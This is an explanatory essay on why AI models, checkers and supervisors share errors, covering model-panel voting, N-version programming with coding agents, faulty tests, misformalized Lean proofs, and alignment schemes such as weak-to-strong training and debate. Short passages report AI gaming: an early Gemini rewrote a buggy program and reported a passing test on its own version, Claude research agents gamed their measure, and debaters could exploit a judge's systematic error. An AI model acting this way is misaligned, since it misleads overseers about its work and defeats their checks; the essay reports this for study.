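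In the worst result, a panel of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 using the retrieved text was unanimously wrong on 9.0% of questions. Its majority vote was wrong on 13%, so more than two-thirds of its errors were unanimous. A hospital that asked a radiologist to review only the questions on which the models disagreed would have missed all of those unanimous errors.

All three models received the same retrieved text, so a misleading passage could have affected them all at once. But synchronized failures increased by an average of only about one question in 200, which is too small to show that this happened. Some questions were also hard for most models. On each of the 15 riskiest, more than half of 34 models working without reference material chose an answer that a radiologist had labeled as potentially harmful.

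### Questions that defeat every model

If every model gets a question wrong, a vote among them can't produce the right answer, and neither can a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the share of such questions. Any method that outputs one of the models' own answers can be right on at most 1 − β of all questions.

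Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β. For two invented panels of three models, A, B and C, the table shows which models fail on each quarter of the questions.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel X | A, B and C | A | B | C |
| Panel Y | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |

In both panels, every model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent, so the correlation is zero for every pair. Yet all three models fail together on 25% of questions in panel X and never in panel Y.

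Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems from MATH-500 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed version that used every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. The gap between the predicted and measured rates grew with the number of models. This would happen if there were a few questions that no model could get right, because adding models wouldn't help with those. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 (7.9%).

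These counts are small, and some of the math failures may be grading errors. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, yet Althoubi found that Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on, answered 97% of MATH-500 problems correctly at least half the time. A grading program that doesn't recognize a correct answer marks it wrong for every model that gives it. Chen had already replaced one grading program because it misjudged long answers.

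Question format also made a large difference. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five models grade the written answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 (12.7%). Chen concludes that models fail together on open-ended tasks but rarely on multiple-choice ones.

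Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right. The same problem affects a result from the Colombian law test, where at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Fifteen random guesses would include the right option 98.7% of the time, so the result doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answer.

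### Choosing a checker from another family

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a checker from a different model family reduces false agreement. They had fifteen open models of 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from five families, judge the same claims from five datasets. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

The researchers read each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether a claim was true and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on labeled claims to read a verdict from the model's internal activity. They used two types of probe, mass-mean and logistic.

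Probes reduced false agreement almost entirely by being more accurate, rather than by making the errors more independent. After the researchers adjusted the output verdicts to accept claims as often as the mass-mean probes did, two models' outputs both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The part that independent errors would produce, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

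Pairing models from different families had the opposite effect. It lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

One reason is that these probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so even independent errors would often overlap. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement. The comparison was also slightly biased against mixed pairs, because two families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement for mass-mean probes was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across families. For logistic probes, it was 8.4% both within and across families.

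False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn more by measuring a particular pair's errors than by checking who made the models.

A drop in correlation would have a larger relative effect with more accurate models. For error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut false agreement by about a quarter, from 2.9% to 2.2%. That would help, but the rate would still be more than four times the 0.5% that independent errors would give.

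### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and for a system in use, nobody may know. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

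The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims. One claim in each pair is false, so the rate of false agreement must be at least this high. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. False agreement is then 10%. If both models also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10 pairs, the floor is 6%. Anyone can calculate the floor without knowing which claims are true.

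The floor misses the other four errors because at least one model rejected the true claim. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent, so they look the same as correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a higher floor from unlabeled verdicts alone. The only guaranteed maximum is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

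On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs both accepted were false, but the floor could guarantee only that 2% to 11% were. These figures are medians over model pairs, corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Across four datasets, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the outputs' false agreement and 5% to 77% of the probes'. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers, whether or not they are right.

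A high floor is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one is weak evidence of safety. Developers also have to make sure that the two claims in each pair contradict each other. If both are true, two models that correctly accept them will count as sharing an error.

The floor doesn't identify which of the remaining accepted claims are false, so Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank them by how likely they seemed to be false. It used the internal activity of both models and reached an AUROC of 0.82 on datasets it had trained on, but only about 0.65 on new ones. Using only one model's activity worked just as well. A simpler method ranked claims by how close the less certain probe was to changing its verdict. With logistic probes, it reached an AUROC of 0.77 and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

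All of these tests used fixed claims, and the models that could reason before answering had reasoning switched off. Errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another wrote, but the study didn't test that.

### Other reasons for agreement

Two models can give the same "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. This would affect accurate models most, since both would give the right answer and be marked wrong. It could explain part of the finding that better models share more errors. Two models may also be marked wrong on an ambiguous question because they chose the same defensible reading and the key uses another.

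The Colombian law test contains examples of both problems. Of its ten hardest questions, two concerned a government resolution that the models didn't have, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training, and one was ambiguous. Another had an answer option that gave a penalty as "thirty percent (10%)". The test itself may cause models to fail together on questions like these.

Ambiguous or mislabeled questions don't explain most of the correlation in the other studies. Kohli repeated the analysis on 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. The nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes, compared with 2.18 on the full set. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 for outputs and 0.36 for probes on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labeling errors.

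Models may also share a preference for options in a particular position. If two models tend to choose A when unsure, their wrong answers will match even if they share no false belief. Reversing the order of the labels in Kohli's main test made almost no difference to the number of effective votes, which was 2.15 after the change. Ding also found that the two smaller GPT models shared wrong answers with Claude models more often than a chance baseline predicts, but describes this comparison as exploratory.

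*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found a stronger position effect. Twenty-four models answered 500 questions four times each, with every option under a new letter each time. Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what the models' overall skill would explain. The largest such pattern depended on the letter of the correct answer, not the content of the question.

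That pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model was right in all four orders, only a marginal pattern remained, and it seemed to come mostly from two pairs of nearly identical models. This is a good reason not to assume that models failing on the same groups of questions lack the same knowledge. The result doesn't show that models rarely fail on the same question, because Ali's analysis sets aside the overlap caused by some questions being harder than others.

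Mistakes in the answer key make the measured correlation between the models' errors too high, while difficult questions and a preference for options in certain positions cause real shared errors. The position preference may disappear when the models have no options to choose from, but a question that is hard for both models will stay hard.

### When a second model helps

A second model is most clearly useful when it has a veto, so that the system acts only on claims both models accept. False agreement can't exceed the lower of their two error rates, so adding the checker never lets more false claims through, though it will probably also reject some true ones. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.26, the checker catches 78% of the false claims that the other model accepts. If the errors were independent, it would catch 95%. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests,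 disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Voting is riskier because weaker models can outvote a better one. Chen tested majority voting in all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier set.

Results were better when the models were similarly accurate. Chen compared three votes from different models with three samples from the best model. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples, and their combined votes were 2.7 points more accurate on average. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

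Ali found that comparing Qwen2.5-7B's answers with those of two larger models detected its mistakes better than comparing 100 of its own samples with each other. Ali chose this test after seeing the data, so it needs repeating, but it fits Chen's result. Models from different developers share many errors, but they can share fewer with each other than one model's samples do.

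## Software versions, tests and proof checkers

Engineers encountered shared errors long before language models existed, when they tried to make software safer by writing several versions of the same program. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs to one specification. The programs run on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority output. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. If they are, and each of three programs fails on one input in 10,000, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million.

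By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used the same approach for signals around Gothenburg. If the two programs gave different outputs, the Airbus system disconnected and the railway signals turned red, so the main danger was both programs making the same mistake. Some advocates also proposed testing software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating every matching output as correct, which would save working out the right answers by hand.

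### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

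Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Two programs from different universities failed together on 325 inputs, so being taught at the same university doesn't explain the shared failures. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees.

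About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch one-off mistakes more easily, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared ones. Their result covers one small program, and they didn't conclude from it that N-version programming is useless. It does show that a calculation based on independence can badly overstate the reliability of the vote.

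### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if the programmers never copy each other or learn from the same book. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give the explanation. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. Two programs picked independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs the system receives, the probability that both fail is

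E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the average failure rates gives only the first term. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Take a system with two inputs that occur equally often. A randomly picked program fails on one with probability 0.4 and on the other with probability 0.6, so it fails half the time on average. Independence predicts that two programs both fail 0.25 of the time, but the true figure is

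0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

If one of the two programs fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too, even though nothing connects them, because the input is probably a harder one.

The excess is small here because the inputs are nearly equally hard. Suppose instead that no program fails on 99% of inputs and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1%, and independence predicts that two programs fail together on one input in a million. They actually do so on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. (The correlation in Bay and Yearick's pooled math answers had the same cause.)

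Eckhardt and Lee calculated how well majority voting among program versions works when some inputs are harder than others. They used a hypothetical but plausible distribution of difficulty, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Using five versions cut failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would be enough under independence. On any input where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

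*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions deliberately developed by different methods, and finds that this can make them less likely to fail together. If a second method reversed the difficulties in the two-input example, two programs, one from each method, would both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, which is lower than if their failures were independent. Only data can show whether two real methods complement each other like this, and there is too little data at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems need.

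### The experiment again, with coding agents

Coding agents have removed the main obstacle to N-version programming, which was the work of writing the same program several times. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

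Again, most of the programs were reliable, but their failures were not independent. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected under independence. Most of that expected number comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, the researchers found 419 coincident failures, compared with 2.70 expected.

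Most of the shared failures came from testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two conditions in the specification require. Many programs, in all three languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a wide, flat triangle, a smaller circle also contains them, so these programs could decide that the points didn't fit when they did. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in how the specification defines an angle.

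Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 groups (68%) never failed. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is worth doing.

The improvement is real, but far smaller than independence would have given. If the programs had the same individual failure rates but failed independently, an average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs, not 131. Judging by the published totals, the other failures came from a cluster of 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of these programs fails on all 419, and there are 5,406 such groups, nearly all of the 5,452 that ever failed.

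Voting worked very well against mistakes that only one program made. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419. That program contributed 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average, so outvoting it explains much of the drop in failures. Voting helped against the shared geometry mistake only when the programs that made it were in the minority. Any one of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex would have produced no failures on its own, though nobody could have known that without the reference program.

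In a second 2026 study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar result on a much wider range of tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8% did.

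On average, 88% of the programs passed every test. Voting raised this share to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with those voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently.

| Versions in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
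| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. The strongest pair reached 0.97. The models were mostly small or old, but Ron and colleagues saw the same kind of clustering with newer ones.

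Programs that seem to fail differently may still share a fault. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. The study's measure of independence also treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of the excess in shared failures comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, though these failures make the vote just as unreliable as those caused by a common flaw.

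### Programs that pass the tests

Most developers test one program instead of running several versions. A model's code can pass the tests and still be wrong, because it resembles a correct solution and often handles exactly the cases a tester would think of. The counting argument for tests is that very few of the programs a model could write would pass a good test suite, so one that passes is almost certainly right. That argument would hold for code typed at random.

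In automatic bug fixing, a plausible patch is a fix that passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined plausible patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. Extrapolating from the suspicious patches they inspected, the researchers estimate that 11.0% of the plausible patches were wrong and that this inflated the bug-fixing tools' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Running every test the projects' developers had written would still have missed 11 of the 22 suspicious patches that the researchers confirmed as wrong.

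The people who wrote those tests hadn't seen the patch, but coding agents now often write the tests too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case. When the same tasks are hard for both the writer and the tester, more mistakes get through than you would expect from multiplying their average error rates, even if the two work independently on each task. Ghanem proposes estimating the effect by dividing the tester's miss rate on the writer's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence.

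Errors can also pass from code to tests more directly, because a model that has just written faulty code has that code in its context when it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this in *On the risk of coding before testing* with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that the models had written for standard coding tasks and asked for tests in various ways. A test suite counted as detecting a fault if one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

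Models detected about 14% of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and 25% when they wrote them in a fresh conversation from the task description alone. All five models did better without the code. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't remove the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the share of the code the tests ran explained it.

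The most likely reason is that some tests had expected outputs taken from the faulty code. Such a test can run the faulty line and still pass. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behavior less than the others did, yet they detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected outputs directly, but they also think incorrect ones are the probable cause.

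Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that few of the benchmarks' own tests exposed, so the rates don't show how often a model's tests miss an ordinary bug. The same model wrote the tests in both conditions, so the comparison measures the harm from seeing the faulty code but doesn't show how many more faults a different model would find.

A model can also test the wrong program. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a case in which an early version of Gemini was given a sorting program with a deliberate bug and asked for a test. The model rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass.

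### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker is a much stronger filter than a test suite. Lean, the most widely used one for AI-written mathematics, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. If the kernel is sound, an invalid proof can't pass, no matter how many attempts the model makes or whether its errors are random, plausible or deliberate. This guarantee doesn't depend on the even-spread assumption or the independence assumption.

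Proof checking does need working software. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 83 reports of ways to prove a falsehood in the proof checker Agda, 74 of which have been resolved. One commenter on the post knows of no holes in the kernel of Lean, another proof checker, but points out that Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile. Lean's developers now offer a separate checking tool designed to withstand deliberate attacks. A model could also add an axiom that the user wouldn't accept, so someone has to check what the proof assumes.

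Even a flawless checker establishes only the formal statement it received. If a model translated that statement from ordinary language, the translation may be wrong, and mathematicians call the result a misformalization. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements:

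- On every non-empty compact set K, there is a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in K. This is the intended theorem.
- The same statement without "non-empty". This is false, because an empty set has no points at all.
- For every y in K, there is a point x in K where f(x) is at least as large as f(y). This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

Requiring a proof exposes a false version of a theorem, because nobody can prove it, but lets through a trivial version, which is easier to prove than the real theorem. A system that keeps whatever it can prove will therefore tend to discard misstatements that are too strong and keep those that are too weak.

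*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translations go wrong by having several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The study accepted a translation if it compiled and two models from different companies both judged it faithful. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 91.5% of a random sample of 59 cases from another system.

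The paper's own agent, built on GPT-5.2, could revise its work using Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) also passed the judges. Human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but failed and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled misstated the original. Lean's feedback produced most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the judges. Error messages help a model produce a statement that Lean accepts, but that statement may no longer be the intended theorem.

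Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements without tools, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83% for each, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's own unaided translations. A closer review of the 54 translations it rejected found only 4 real errors, or about 1% of the statements given to the two models. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers and had written some of the translations, so shared errors could have made that number too low. Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent that the judge had graded differently, which gives the low number some independent support. Zhang and colleagues had found earlier that their rule rarely accepts a bad translation, but they hadn't established this for the new models.

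Textbook statements are also easier to translate than research problems, and even collections maintained by experts contain misstatements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of open problems in Lean, has corrected 291 misstatements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in a standard benchmark lacked necessary information or came with a wrong solution. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, resolved problem 124 in an online list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* now regularly run AI provers on their statements, partly because a surprisingly easy proof is a good sign of a misstatement.

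The same gap exists when developers prove that software is correct. A definition can accidentally make the theorem trivial, or a model can simplify a complicated program and verify only the simpler version, leaving the bugs in the original. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that only their own "(hopefully random) mistakes" affect the statements. The checker only compares the proof with the statement, so it can't catch a mistake in the statement, whether or not the mistake is random.

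## Alignment proposals that need errors to average out

Voting, review and testing can catch mistakes in finished outputs, but proposals for aligning advanced AI (getting it to do what its developers intend) also have to deal with mistakes in the supervision that shapes the system. These proposals allow for some errors from copies of a model, labels, human judges and learned scores, and several assume that the errors will average out over many samples. Averaging removes errors that vary from one sample to the next but not errors that recur, which training can make more common.

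### Combining unreliable agents

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano was working on a way to build strong AI systems from weaker ones. Many copies of a weak agent would work on a problem together, a new model would learn to imitate the group, and the cycle would repeat. But a group can be less reliable than its members. If ten copies each have a 1% chance of behaving badly and any one of them can spoil the result, the group fails almost 10% of the time.

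Christiano proposed reliability amplification to offset this. The system samples three agents, lets them confer, and has each propose an action. All three then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the system picks one with the most votes. If one agent is bad, the other two can outvote it, provided they recognize good proposals. If each agent fails with probability ε, the probability that at least two fail is about 3ε², so a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

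The vote has to remove failures faster than combining agents adds them. With groups of ten, one full cycle turns a failure rate of ε into about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². A rate of 0.1% falls to 0.03% after one cycle and to about 0.003% after two, but a rate of 1% rises to 3% after one.

These figures assume that the three agents fail independently. If a share c of the failures instead affects all three at once, the vote removes none of those, and each cycle multiplies the failure rate by at least 10c. When c is more than a tenth, the failure rate grows with each cycle, however low it starts.

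The scheme needs failures to occur by chance, but bad proposals don't have to differ from each other, because two bad agents already count as a defeat. In Christiano's model, each draw produces either an agent that behaves well on every input or, with probability ε, an adversary. One commenter objected that a real agent might be very likely to fail on particular inputs, and that voting would make those failures even more likely. Christiano replied that such failures belong to a separate problem, security amplification, which means making it harder to find an input that causes bad behavior.

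*Universality and security amplification* describes a group of agents that breaks each complicated input into pieces simple enough for its members to handle safely. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one agent, and repeating the process might make attacks infeasible. This works only if every input below some level of complexity is safe and every input above it can be broken into strictly simpler pieces. Christiano has since concluded that his original procedure for breaking inputs down can't achieve this alone.

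Voting can also fail when good answers are too scattered. Suppose a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If the agents can't agree on which good answer to support, voting won't filter out the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. To study this problem, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the human. They trained the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one had closed:

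gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The three terms are accuracies, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it.

The student's success depends on which mistakes the labels contain. Suppose a supervisor labels statements as true or false and gets 20% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the correct label is more likely for every kind of statement, so a student with enough examples can learn to be right nearly all the time. If the supervisor instead gets exactly the longest 20% wrong, the labels follow a consistent rule, and a student that learns this rule perfectly will also get the longest 20% wrong.

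Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions and simple classifiers. When the student had all the features it needed to imitate the supervisor, it did little better than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to imitate. The student was about as accurate as the original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

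In an extreme case, where every prompt included the supervisor's verdict, the average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. A modified training method, which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the labels, had recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks but recovered only 0.046 with the verdict in the prompt.

Students trained on ordinary labels from a weak model copied some but not all of its mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels.

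The hopeful argument is that a strong model has already learned much of what it needs, so the labels only have to indicate the task. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

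### What the student inherits

More recent theory makes the difference between the two kinds of error exact, at least for simple students. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students whose predictions are the best fit to their labels using a fixed set of features. Split the supervisor's mean squared error into a part a that those features can reproduce and a part b that they can't. Let A be the error the student would make with perfect labels. Then

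supervisor's error = a + b,

student's error = a + A.

The student filters out b but inherits all of a, however many examples it sees. Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students with very different errors. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A teacher's errors can arise by chance and still be systematic for the student. If the teacher learned from a limited random sample, a different sample would have produced different errors, but once its training is over, it makes the same ones each time. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) shows that extra labels from the teacher don't reduce these errors on features that both models use. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) likewise finds that a student copies the teacher's error one for one on the features it learns and filters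 out much of the rest.

Developers would like to know whether the student has improved on its supervisor without needing correct labels. One line of research, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) extends, suggests using the disagreement between the two:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − remainder).

If the remainder is small, a student that disagrees more with its supervisor must have improved more. Such analyses often assume that the student can represent the truth.

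To show what can happen without that assumption, Li and Cai construct two situations with the same supervisors, labels and students but different correct answers. The student disagrees with its first supervisor by the same amount in both, yet its squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one and 3 lower in the other. Any method that uses no correct labels cannot distinguish the two situations, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved on the supervisor.

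Adding supervisors doesn't remove the problem, because disagreements among them can't reveal an error they all share. A limited number of correct labels can reveal it, and that number depends on how many open questions there are about the supervisors. It doesn't have to grow with the size of the student. These results cover students that learn linearly from their labels, and a whole language model doesn't learn that way in ordinary training.

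Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a familiar systematic error. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model may rely on the background to identify the animal. In their theory, a student with enough labels always outperforms its teacher if unusual backgrounds are equally common in the teacher's training data and the student's. If they aren't, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about gave consistent gains across ten pairs of models, but this remedy requires the student to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

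Stopping training early can also help. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes small image-recognition networks and finds that, with plenty of data, the student first corrects wrong labels, but further training can make the student worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long, and attributes the student's main limits to the weak model and the training objective.

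The largest reported improvement came from AI agents doing the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test with two small Qwen models. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes gamed the measure in ways nobody had anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains didn't carry over to production. The agents could also test their ideas on an evaluation server, but calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels, which developers won't have when nobody can judge the strong model's answers.

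### Human judges in a debate

Another approach, AI safety via debate, helps the human supervisor by having two AI systems argue about a question. A person or a model of a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for the flaw. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on this method. They write that the judges' "random errors should wash out over the course of training", and that only systematic errors worry them.

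Debate training can tolerate a judge's errors if they are random. If the judge picks the wrong winner 10% of the time regardless of what the debaters say, an honest debater who should win still wins 90% of the time, so training favors honesty. But suppose the judge is wrong 10% of the time because one kind of false argument always succeeds and appears in 10% of debates. A debater who learns to use that argument will win every time. Training then makes the argument more common, and the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed.

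Buhl and colleagues therefore require limits on both the human judges' systematic errors and any that a model adds when it imitates the judges. They suggest testing people in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not apply to other subjects. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

In the sketch, Buhl and colleagues are more cautious about errors that remain after training. They assume that each one has the worst possible consequence, as if the agent had chosen it to do harm. They then argue that the agent's surroundings should limit the damage. For example, the agent works in a data center with no outside connection, and its developers reset it regularly.

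They also propose holding several debates about each research paper the agent produces and using the paper only if it passes all of them. As with other repeated checks, the extra debates don't help if the paper contains an argument that always fools the judge.

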